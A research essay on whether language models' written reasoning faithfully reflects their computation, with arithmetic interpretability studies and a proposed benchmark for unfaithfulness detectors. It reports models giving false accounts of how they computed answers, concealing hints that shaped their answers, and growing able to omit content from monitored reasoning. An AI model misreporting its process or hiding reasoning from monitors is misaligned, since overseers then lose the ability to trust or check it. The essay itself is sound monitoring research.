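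Timing is harder to use. ACT-R can specify that a retrieval took 2.4 seconds, and a language model trained on its traces could learn to write "2.4 seconds" in the right place, but that number would describe how long the simulated person took, not the language model. At most, ACT-R's times could suggest which steps are difficult, and researchers could then check whether the language model makes more errors on those steps.

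A better reason to use a cognitive architecture is that its models can change strategy, whereas the maze and iGSM experiments use one procedure throughout. A Soar model of subtraction can reach an impasse when it first encounters a zero, work out what to do, and then use a new rule on later problems. A series of its traces would contain a change of procedure at a known point, so researchers could test whether a language model trained on the series learns to write the change in the right place. The Tower of Hanoi models could supply similar series that include the searching and false starts of real learners.

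None of this would reveal how the language model computes its answers, just as a complete specification of A* did not reveal this in the maze experiments.

The maze results also suggest a control for experiments that train language models on ACT-R's steps, as LLM-ACTR did. Researchers could train a second model on ACT-R records from unrelated problems. If it predicted human decisions as well as the first model, the improvement from training couldn't be due to learning the steps that lead to each decision.

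## Evidence from inside the model: addition with carries

Researchers study how a language model computes an answer by recording its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and altering them to see how the output changes. Addition suits this work because a short program can list the carry into every column of any sum. If a model adds column by column, some part of its activations should represent each carry, and changing that part should change the answer predictably.

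### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found that it estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit at the same time:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| read the numbers | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
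| look up the combination | something near 36 plus something near 60 | a 6 plus a 9 |
| result | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Together, the two results give 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. In general, if the estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit is enough to pick out the right sum, so a model that adds this way doesn't need to work out a carry.

Looking up 6 plus 9 is the part of Haiku's method that most resembles how people add. Pupils memorise the same fact, and an ACT-R model would retrieve it as a chunk. But the chunk would be "6 + 9 = 15", which includes the 1 to carry, while the component in Haiku supplies only the 5.

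Neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of Haiku, made of 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few hundred features are active at any point in the text, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. To see what the addition features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

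The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's account by altering Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, Haiku answered 91, although by the same pattern 6 + 6 would give 92. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

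The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, Haiku was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal, which can be calculated from the year the journal began. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

These experiments are good evidence that both paths contribute to the answer, but they don't rule out other contributions. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one position in the text to another.

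### A false explanation, not an unfaithful trace

The researchers told Haiku to give the sum in one word, then asked how it had got 95. Haiku described column addition with a carried 1. When the researchers traced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before, so Haiku's explanation was false as far as the graph shows. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

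But Haiku had written no reasoning before it answered. If it had written the sum out column by column, it might have used the carried 1 it had written when it added the tens. So the way it adds without writing doesn't show how it adds when it writes out the steps.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives examples in which researchers compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal computation. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, and judged the trace faithful. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. The conclusion that no calculation took place is less certain, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed it.

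### Heuristics, clocks and separate digits

Nikankin and colleagues describe another way language models might add, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 200 and 290, and together favour the right number. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with this.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) proposes that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which works like turning a dial. On a dial with ten positions, starting at 0 and turning 6 places and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. On a dial with a hundred positions, turning 36 places and then 59 more ends at 95. Neither dial needs a separate carry from the units to the tens.

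In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) present evidence that models work out each digit separately. In Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models, they looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. They then tested these neurons by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the activations of the neurons for the units column with those from 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first.

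Across 200 pairs of sums, patching the units neurons in Llama 3 8B changed the answer in this way 51% of the time, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. The groups of neurons were large. Together they contained about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of the 8B model.

None of these sums involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. They took the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and patched them into 347 + 231. If these neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose the most, so the units digit changed but the carry didn't reach the tens. They conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere. This is plausible, but they had chosen the neurons using sums without carries,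 so their search was unlikely to find neurons that deal only with carries.

The digit-by-digit account and the heuristics account may describe the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues examined individual neurons and found one in the units group that responded to even answers and one in the hundreds group that responded to answers from 900 to 999. They call this analysis preliminary.

### Reading a carry with a probe

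A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether there is a carry into the tens column. If it predicts correctly on new problems, the activations contain that information.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The form of the sum became readable first, then the carries and the total, and then the separate digits of the answer. Carries were almost perfectly readable by layer 19, and the correct answer became the model's top prediction only in the last nine layers. This order looks like a procedure with stages.

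But the total became readable at about the same depth as the carries. Anyone who knows the total and the two numbers can work out the carries, so the probes may have detected a by-product of the answer rather than a step towards it. Yan did not test this by altering the activations.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, combined probes with such alterations in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers released versions from successive stages of training: after it had learned from example answers, after it had learned from preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning. Dalton gave the first and last versions sums of two, four and six digits and trained probes on both. The table compares the probes, averaged over all layers, with always guessing the more common value:

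| Probe target | Position in the text | Guessing | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry into a column | end of the question | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| carry into a column | two thirds through the trace | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| carry out of a column | end of the question | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| carry out of a column | two thirds through the trace | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
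| digit of the answer | end of the question | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

Dalton concludes that probes can read carries about equally well in both versions. This holds at the end of the question, though the probes are far from perfect there. Partway through the trace, they are barely more accurate than guessing. Each probe was trained on at most 192 problems, which is few for activations of 4,096 numbers, so better-trained probes might read carries more accurately.

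### Changing the carry

A probe could read the carry perfectly even if the model didn't use it, so Dalton tried to change the carry inside the model, in sums where the change should affect only one digit of the answer. For example, in 4263 + 1528, the units add up to 11, so the tens column is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 and the answer is 5791. If the carry were 0, the tens digit would be 8 and the answer 5781. Dalton counted an intervention as a success only if the model gave exactly the answer that follows from the changed carry.

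In the simplest intervention, Dalton shifted the activations along the direction that a probe associates with a carry, until they looked typical of the opposite carry value. Over 73 problems, this moved the model towards the predicted answer no more than shifts of the same size in random directions did.

Another method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of an activation to swap. It adjusts its choice on pairs of sums with opposite carries, so that the swap comes as close as possible to changing the answer the way a different carry would. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs and tested it on 64 new ones. It produced the predicted answer in one test pair (1.6%) for the first version of the model and eight (12.5%) for the final version. It also did badly on the pairs Dalton used to choose its settings (3.1% and 9.4%), so it hadn't found a swap that worked on those pairs but failed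 on new ones.

Dalton also tried activation patching, replacing the activations at the eight positions just before the model worked on the chosen column. Across 64 pairs, this didn't change the carry and never produced the predicted answer in either version. It left all the other digits unchanged in 92.2% of cases.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with carries in other models. Their example replaces the carry in 17 + 25, which is 1, with the carry in 30 + 47, which is 0, so a model that uses the carry should answer 32 instead of 42. With alignment search at the best layer, Gemma-2's answers matched the prediction 35% of the time, which they say is no better than chance, and Llama-3.1's matched 65% of the time, which they call a faint sign of success.

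The same method worked much better on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers looked for a component that records the position of the correct option, the best layers matched the predictions 93% of the time for Gemma-2 and 91% for Llama-3.1. Alignment search can therefore find some of the variables that language models use, so its failure on carries is more informative.

### A wrong hypothesis or a weak tool

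The interventions may have failed because these models don't calculate a carry. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit has no carry for the researcher to swap.

Some of Dalton's other results also fit column addition poorly. People who add by columns start with the units, so writing the answer from right to left should suit the method. When Dalton asked for the digits in that order, the final version's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence, because the format is unfamiliar and the two conditions used different sums. Sums in which a carry passed through every column were the easiest for all three versions, with at least 96.8% correct, but some of these, such as 9999 + 1, may be easy to recognise.

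Alternatively, the models may use a carry but represent it differently from a simple 0 or 1. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers, where the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For the column at position p:

Φₚ = rₚ₊₁/10 + rₚ₊₂/100 + …

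Here rₚ₊₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, before any carry, and rₚ₊₂ is the same sum for the column after that. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

If the model's estimate of the potential is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the potential is close to a whole number. The potential at the hundreds column is 0.99 in 245 + 354 and exactly 1 in 245 + 355, so a tiny error could turn 599 into 699. Wen and colleagues found this pattern of errors and estimated the noise at a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong 42% of the time at a potential of 0.99 and almost never at 1.51. A process model of schoolroom addition doesn't predict this pattern, because a pupil working from the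 right knows each carry before reaching the next column.

Wen and colleagues also changed the digit that Qwen3-4B wrote by shifting its final-layer activations from the pattern typical of a 4 with a carry of 1 towards the pattern typical of a 5 with a carry of 2. They take this as evidence that the model uses the carry potential. However, the two patterns differ in the digit as well as the carry, and the final layer determines the model's next word, so the shift may have produced the 5 directly rather than through the carry. The pattern of errors is better evidence for their account.

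A continuous potential could explain why swapping a 0 for a 1 failed in Olmo-3, but nobody has tested this explanation in that model. The swap may also have failed because the intervention was too limited. Dalton's main patch changed eight positions at layer 27 of 32. The rest of the text still held information about the original carry, and the model may have used that instead. Dalton says the results can't distinguish a carry spread over many parts of the model from a poor choice of where and how to intervene.

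The model described in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) could serve as a control, because it was trained specifically for addition and researchers had fully verified how it works. If alignment search failed to find how that model handles carries, the search's failure in Olmo-3 would be weak evidence against the column method. If it succeeded, the failure in Olmo-3 would be stronger evidence, though a large general-purpose model may store the same information in a more complicated way.

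Internal methods are meant to identify the procedure a model actually uses, which bears directly on whether its trace is faithful. They have identified parts of the procedure Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for one kind of sum. They haven't shown whether Olmo-3 adds by columns, so a researcher who found "carry the 1" in its trace couldn't use these results to judge whether the trace is faithful.

ACT-R and Soar models could suggest other steps to look for, such as retrieving a number fact, but failing to find them would be just as ambiguous. A successful swap would be easier to interpret, though it would establish only the step the researcher changed.

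### Carries written in the trace

A trace can also contain a carry as text, which is easier to locate than a pattern of activations. Dalton tested whether Olmo-3 uses these written carries by blocking its access to chosen statements while it continued a trace. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did little more damage than blocking a random one. The model may have recovered the carry from the statement before the blocked one, which often gives the same information.

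Dalton then blocked both the statement that produced the carry and the one that applied it, and compared this with blocking a random pair. These were the shares of final answers that were correct:

| Version of Olmo-3 | Nothing blocked | Random pair blocked | Carry pair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| after example answers | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| after preference training | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
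| after reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Dalton's main measure was how often the digit in the relevant column changed. On that measure, the carry pair mattered significantly more than a random pair for the final version, but for the first version the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The experiment was small. Dalton reports a sample of 51 problems, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number of problems out of 28, so the accuracy figures may be based on only 28.

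Blocking the carry pair also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so one missing carry can't explain all the damage. The damage still suggests that the final version relies on this part of its trace. The earlier finding that carries lengthen traces could not show that.

In another experiment, Dalton gave models complete traces that led to wrong answers. The experiment used ten sums that both the first and final versions answered correctly without a trace, but for which the first version had written a trace ending in a mistake. Given that trace up to the final answer, the first version repeated the wrong answer for all ten sums, and the final version for seven. The trace clearly affected the answers, but the models may have copied a result already in it without following the steps.

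The edit suggested earlier for subtraction would be more informative here too. A researcher would change one written carry from 1 to 0, leave the rest of the trace alone, and check whether the next digit changes as column addition predicts.

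## How a benchmark based on cognitive models would work

Changing one written carry tests one step of one trace. A benchmark has to judge many traces by rules fixed beforehand, and an ACT-R or Soar model can do only part of that work. The full design would have seven steps:

1. List the plausible procedures for the task, including ones that people don't use.
2. Write each procedure as a process model and run it to get its sequence of states.
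3. Choose problems on which the procedures differ.
4. Convert the language model's free-text trace into the same kind of states.
5. Score how well the trace matches each procedure.
6. Find out which procedure the language model follows, using evidence other than what the trace describes.
7. Call a mismatch unfaithful only if the trace describes one procedure and the independent evidence supports another.

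The simple version of the proposal goes straight from scoring to a verdict, with a human procedure as the only standard.

### Procedures and states

As in Soar, a state describes the problem at one moment, such as the digits on the page. For 52 − 18, the list of procedures should include decomposition, equal additions and at least one method that no school teaches. The last column below adapts to subtraction the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds:

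| Stage | Decomposition | Equal additions | Estimate and last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjust or estimate | top number becomes 4 tens and 12 units | top becomes 5 tens and 12 units, bottom becomes 2 tens and 8 units | the answer is near 33 |
| units | 12 − 8 = 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | the answer ends in 4 |
| tens | 4 − 1 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 34 is the nearest number to 33 that ends in 4 |

All three methods give 34, so the researcher needs problems and measurements that distinguish them by their intermediate states or typical errors. But different methods can produce the same error. If the estimate is too high, at 40, the third method gives 44, which is also what a pupil gets by borrowing and forgetting to reduce the tens.

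A process model produces far more states than anyone would write down. An ACT-R run logs every retrieval and every shift of attention, but a trace can leave out "look one column to the left" and still be faithful. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which states a trace must include. A reasonable rule is to require the states that would change the answer if they were different, such as the 5 becoming a 4. ACT-R's runs also vary, so the reference for each procedure should be a set of possible sequences with their frequencies.

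### Turning a trace into states

Psychologists who used think-aloud protocols had to do this conversion by hand, which is one reason the method fell out of favour. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated it in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the person's search. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation. If a player starting with 1, 2, 3 and 4 says "four threes are twelve", the graph has a link from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 12.

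About a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. After these and some other exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained. Thinking aloud slowed people down by about seven seconds per problem, but the same problems were hard with and without it.

To check the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. They compared graphs by edit distance, which is roughly the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, adjusted for size. All seven language models tested agreed with the human coders less than the human coders agreed with each other, but for the best three, the two ranges of agreement overlapped considerably. Hand coding the 50 attempts took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average, so coding all of the attempts would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74.

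That is good enough for studying averages over thousands of attempts, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but a benchmark has to judge single traces. Some of the findings also depended on which model did the coding. When Claude did it, people who set one subgoal solved the problem 65% of the time, compared with 53% for people who set none. The patterns involving subgoals were weaker or not significant when the other two models did the coding. Those models made more coding errors, so Claude's result is probably more accurate, but a benchmark should still use at least two coders and give no verdict where they disagree.

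The pipeline's error check would also need changing. A program checked each graph for mistakes, such as a wrong result for an operation, and had the language model fix them. That makes sense when most mistakes are the coder's, but in a benchmark with mal-rules it could correct the solver's own mistakes. For example, a trace that used 8 − 2 for the units of 52 − 18 might be coded as ordinary borrowing. Wurgaft and colleagues also gave the coder the player's submitted answer. A coder given the answer may fill in steps that lead to it, so it is safer to hide both the answer and the list of candidate procedures.

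Written traces avoid the problems of transcribing speech, but some remarks, whether spoken or written, don't correspond to any state in the search. One example from Wurgaft and colleagues is "There has to be some multiplication here," which is about the search but isn't a move in it.

### Scoring the match

The score should allow for coding errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the coder identifies the adjustment step correctly 90% of the time and otherwise confuses decomposition with equal additions. The coder is then nine times as likely to code a trace as decomposition when the text describes decomposition as when it describes equal additions. Two such traces would give odds of 81 to 1 if the coder's errors were independent. They may not be, because a coder that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again.

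The score should also allow a result of "undetermined". A trace that consists of "52 − 18 = 34" should get that result rather than a low mark, because it matches every procedure equally well. Odds of a million to one in favor of a procedure would still establish only which procedure the text describes, whereas most existing tests of faithfulness are meant to find out what the model did.

### Planted hints

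In a hint test, the researcher adds a hint to the question, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six types of hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a study by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Results therefore depend heavily on the model and the test.

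Adding a hint to the prompt lets the experimenter know one cause of the model's answer. Suppose a model answers 34 to 52 − 18, but answers 44 when the prompt mentions that a teacher got 44. If its trace then presents a calculation leading to 44 and never mentions the teacher, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. This is the kind of independent evidence the design needs, but it covers only one influence. A hint can't show whether the model subtracted by decomposition or by equal additions, and it won't change the answer if the model has high confidence in its subtraction.

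### Early answering

Another test is to cut the trace short and have the model answer immediately. If the model answers correctly after only the first line, it didn't need the rest of the trace.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the activations of nine open models to estimate how strongly each model favoured the correct answer after each step of a trace. They then compared when the model seemed to settle on that answer with when it first appeared in the trace. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the trace contained further deliberation after the model's preference was already stable. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

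This is fairly strong evidence that much of the text had no effect on the answer. It shows when a model settled on its answer but not how, which is what a process model specifies. A pupil might see at once that 52 − 18 is 34, then write out the columns as a check. The pupil also settled on the answer early, but the columns may still be a true record of the check.

### Inserted mistakes

The researcher can also change a step and see whether later steps change with it. Suppose the trace for the subtraction begins with "the units need a borrow, 12 − 8 = 4, and the tens digit becomes 4". The researcher changes the tens digit to 3, deletes everything after it so that the model can't copy the result from a later line, and lets the model continue.

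| How the model continues | Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 1 = 2 | 24 | it relied on the written 3 |
| 4 − 1 = 3, without comment | 34 | it ignored the written 3 |
| it points out that 5 less 1 is 4, then writes 4 − 1 = 3 | 34 | it read the 3 and corrected it |

The answer 24 is convenient because neither of the two mal-rules discussed earlier produces it; they give 46 and 44. The researcher would still repeat the edit on many problems and compare the results with those from traces cut at the same place but not changed.

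A score based only on final answers would not distinguish the last two rows, although a model that corrects the 3 has plainly read it. Capable models will probably correct an obvious slip like this one, so many edits may give no clear result. An answer of 24 shows only that the model used the tens digit after the edit. It doesn't show how the model arrived at the original 4.

Readers are poor at guessing what such experiments will find. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces of easy school mathematics problems and recorded which later sentences changed. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The task was perhaps harder than it sounds. In one example, the influential sentence was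 "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing it changed what the model wrote next, which affects the order of the text but not necessarily the arithmetic, so a benchmark should track changes in states and ignore changes in wording.

Edits also force models to continue text they wouldn't have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by resampling. They stop a trace just before a step and just after it, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and compare how often it reaches its original answer. In one trace, a remark about a possible error in a coordinate raised that rate from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-sounding remark earlier had no effect. Language models that read the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise.

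Resampling works badly on 52 − 18. A good model will reach 34 nearly every time from any point, because it can regenerate a missing line. Every step would then seem unimportant, even if the model used each one.

### Consistency across problems

A trace that describes a procedure also implies answers to other problems. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose checking, and training, models for agreement between what they say about their behaviour and how they behave on related inputs. For example, if a trace describes always taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, it implies that the model will answer 46 to 52 − 18 and 301 to 407 − 108. If the model answers 46 and then 299, either the trace was wrong or the model changed its method, and testing it on more problems could help show which. This check doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it can only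 distinguish between procedures that give different answers.

### Human labels

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The traces came from four models and covered logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. The experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, selective explanations and reasoning that seemed written to justify an answer. Of 790 correct answers, 185 came with a trace they labelled unfaithful. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

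Shen and colleagues then tested eleven automatic detectors against the labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that are flagged. On math problems answered by Llama 3.1 8B, inserting mistakes scored 66.7 out of 100, early answering 53.3 and random guessing 37.4. Language models that only read the trace did best overall.

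The readers' success is hard to interpret because the experts also worked from the text. Two readers with similar instructions should agree, whether or not they are right about the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of column addition has no missing steps or contradictions, so it would probably have passed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a model's internal reasoning in their setting, and they use visible signs as a substitute. In a benchmark based on process models, labels like these could help check the coding of the text, but they can't supply the independent evidence.

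### When to call a trace unfaithful

With a coded trace and some independent evidence, the possible verdicts are these:

| The trace describes | The independent evidence supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| decomposition | decomposition | no sign of unfaithfulness |
| decomposition | estimate and last digit | unfaithful about how it got the tens |
| decomposition | several procedures equally | no verdict |
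| a procedure not on the list | anything | add the procedure and score again |

Most traces might receive no verdict at first. The benchmark should report how many traces have no verdict, since a researcher could otherwise make a detector look accurate by leaving out every difficult case.

Without the independent evidence, flagging every trace that departs from the standard human procedure can mislabel faithful traces as unfaithful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and the comparison flags 80 of them. Of the 900 faithful traces, 360 accurately describe a method other than the standard one. The comparison flags these too, so 360 of the 440 flagged traces are faithful.

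| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfaithful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| faithful | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The comparison catches 80% of the unfaithful traces, but only 80 of its 440 flags (18%) are correct. The other 360 flags are on faithful traces from models that used another method. If independent evidence clears 324 of these traces, 116 flags remain, and 69% of them are correct.

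Some summary scores make this problem harder to see than others. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they flag by the share of good cases they don't. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If only 10 of the 1,000 traces were unfaithful and the flagging rates stayed the same, the score would still be 0.48, but just 2% of the flags would be right. The score is useful for comparing detectors on different collections of traces, but anyone acting on the flags also needs to know how often they are right.

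### Testing the detectors on a known procedure

ACT-R and Soar models could also be used to test the detectors themselves, which doesn't require language models to think like people. All the detectors described so far are hard to evaluate because nobody knows for certain which traces are faithful. In an ACT-R or Soar run, the researcher can read every step. A program could turn the log of a run into a true narration, then alter that narration to make a false one, and the researcher could see which detectors tell the two apart. No published test of this kind seems to exist, so the rest of this section argues for what one could show.

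The simplest version uses two subtraction models and two narrations, each of which leads to 34:

| | Narration of decomposition | Narration of equal additions |
|---|---|---|
| run by decomposition | true | false |
| run by equal additions | false | true |

A detector that uses only the problem, the narration and the answer gets the same input in both cells of a column. If all four combinations are equally common, it will be right half the time, however sophisticated it is. The experiment hardly needs running for such detectors, but it shows that although they can find badly written or inconsistent narrations, they cannot find a good narration of the wrong procedure.

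In a subtler case, a Soar model works out how to borrow across a zero the first time it solves such a problem, learns a rule through chunking, and applies that rule to the next one. A narration of working out how to borrow would be accurate only for the first problem. A language model would be doing something similar if it remembered a solution but wrote out a derivation anyway.

Detectors that edit the text need a different setup, because an ordinary ACT-R model doesn't read narrations of its own run. If a researcher changed "becomes 4" to "becomes 3" in the narration, the model would still answer 34, and the test would wrongly count a true narration as unfaithful. To make the test fair, the modeller could build two versions of the model. One writes the 4 on the page and looks at it again before subtracting the tens, while the other keeps the 4 in its goal buffer. Editing the page should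 change the first version's answer to 24 and leave the second's at 34, even though the same account of borrowing is true of both. An edit therefore measures whether a system uses what it has written, and a benchmark should report that separately from whether the description is accurate.

A modeller can also build in hints, for example by adding a rule that copies a suggested answer whenever the model fails to retrieve a number fact. With the earlier settings, in which each retrieval succeeds 92% of the time, the model would need the hint on only a few attempts, and the log would record which ones. The researcher could then measure how often a hint test correctly identifies the attempts that used the hint, which is impossible with a language model whose computation is unknown.

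### From ACT-R to neural networks

A detector that fails these tests because it lacks the necessary information, as a text-only judge does, would be a poor choice for language models. Passing would tell us much less about whether a detector works on them, because an ACT-R model's buffers have readable contents, while a language model spreads information over thousands of numbers. A detector could find "4" in a buffer labelled "top tens digit" and still fail completely on activations, as the attempts to swap carries in Olmo-3 suggest.

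Detectors that measure the probability a model assigns to each word can't be tested on ACT-R, which assigns no such probabilities. Another difference is that the program writes the narration after the run, while a language model's trace becomes part of the model's input as it is generated. A true narration of an ACT-R run is therefore more like an explanation given after the answer than a reasoning trace, except in versions that read their own notes.

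Error rates measured on the benchmark wouldn't apply to real AI traces either. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of true ACT-R narrations, that figure would be little help in estimating its false alarm rate on real traces, which are longer and messier.

An intermediate stage would make sense, using small neural networks whose procedure researchers have verified, such as the addition model mentioned in the discussion of carries. A researcher could pair true and false narrations with that network in the same way. A detector that worked on ACT-R and then on the verified network would be worth testing on a large model. It might still fail there, because large models may contain several procedures for the same sum and switch between them, which a small network trained for one task doesn't need to do.

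### Tasks that need no trace

If a model can solve a problem without a written trace, the trace may play no part in producing the answer, and models can solve more and more problems this way. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by how long people take to answer the hardest questions that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The human times come from existing data, small trials and, for some questions, a language model's estimates. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, the figure had doubled about once a year and passed three minutes with GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The researchers' median forecast was that it could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

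It seems to have gone up faster than that. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. The two studies measure human time differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but two-digit subtraction takes people far less time than either figure.

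OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies better text prediction by base models and some changes in architecture as causes of lower monitorability. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence on text prediction. It also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so would let the model do more calculation before writing each word. If both trends continue, the tasks with the best human data will soon be among those where traces matter least.

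The tasks are still useful, because a model that can subtract without a trace may still use the trace when it writes one, and editing the trace can show whether it does. But researchers should first run every problem without a trace and report the results for easy and hard problems separately. Du and colleagues found that responses to harder mathematics problems were more likely to contain at least one step that clearly changed the outcome, and they cite earlier work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a good score on hard problems also applies to easy ones.

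Using longer numbers is the obvious way to make subtraction problems harder. A process model of column subtraction can handle 30 digits as easily as three, but psychologists tested it on children doing school exercises, and nobody knows how well it describes what a person does by the twentieth column.

The main results should come from traces in the model's usual format. Telling the model to write down every borrow would make the coding easier, but borrows written on request are weak evidence because models can partly control what appears in their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this kind of control.

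### Textbook solutions

Another drawback of subtraction and the Tower of Hanoi is that language models have been trained on many worked solutions to both. Changing the numbers prevents a model from recalling a particular answer, but the model can still write a stock phrase such as "borrow 1 from the 5" for any pair of digits.

Du and colleagues' results may partly reflect this. Fewer responses had an important step on the easier problem sets, but those sets were also better known. The study can't separate the effects of ease and familiarity, and a benchmark could do so only by including problems that are easy but unfamiliar.

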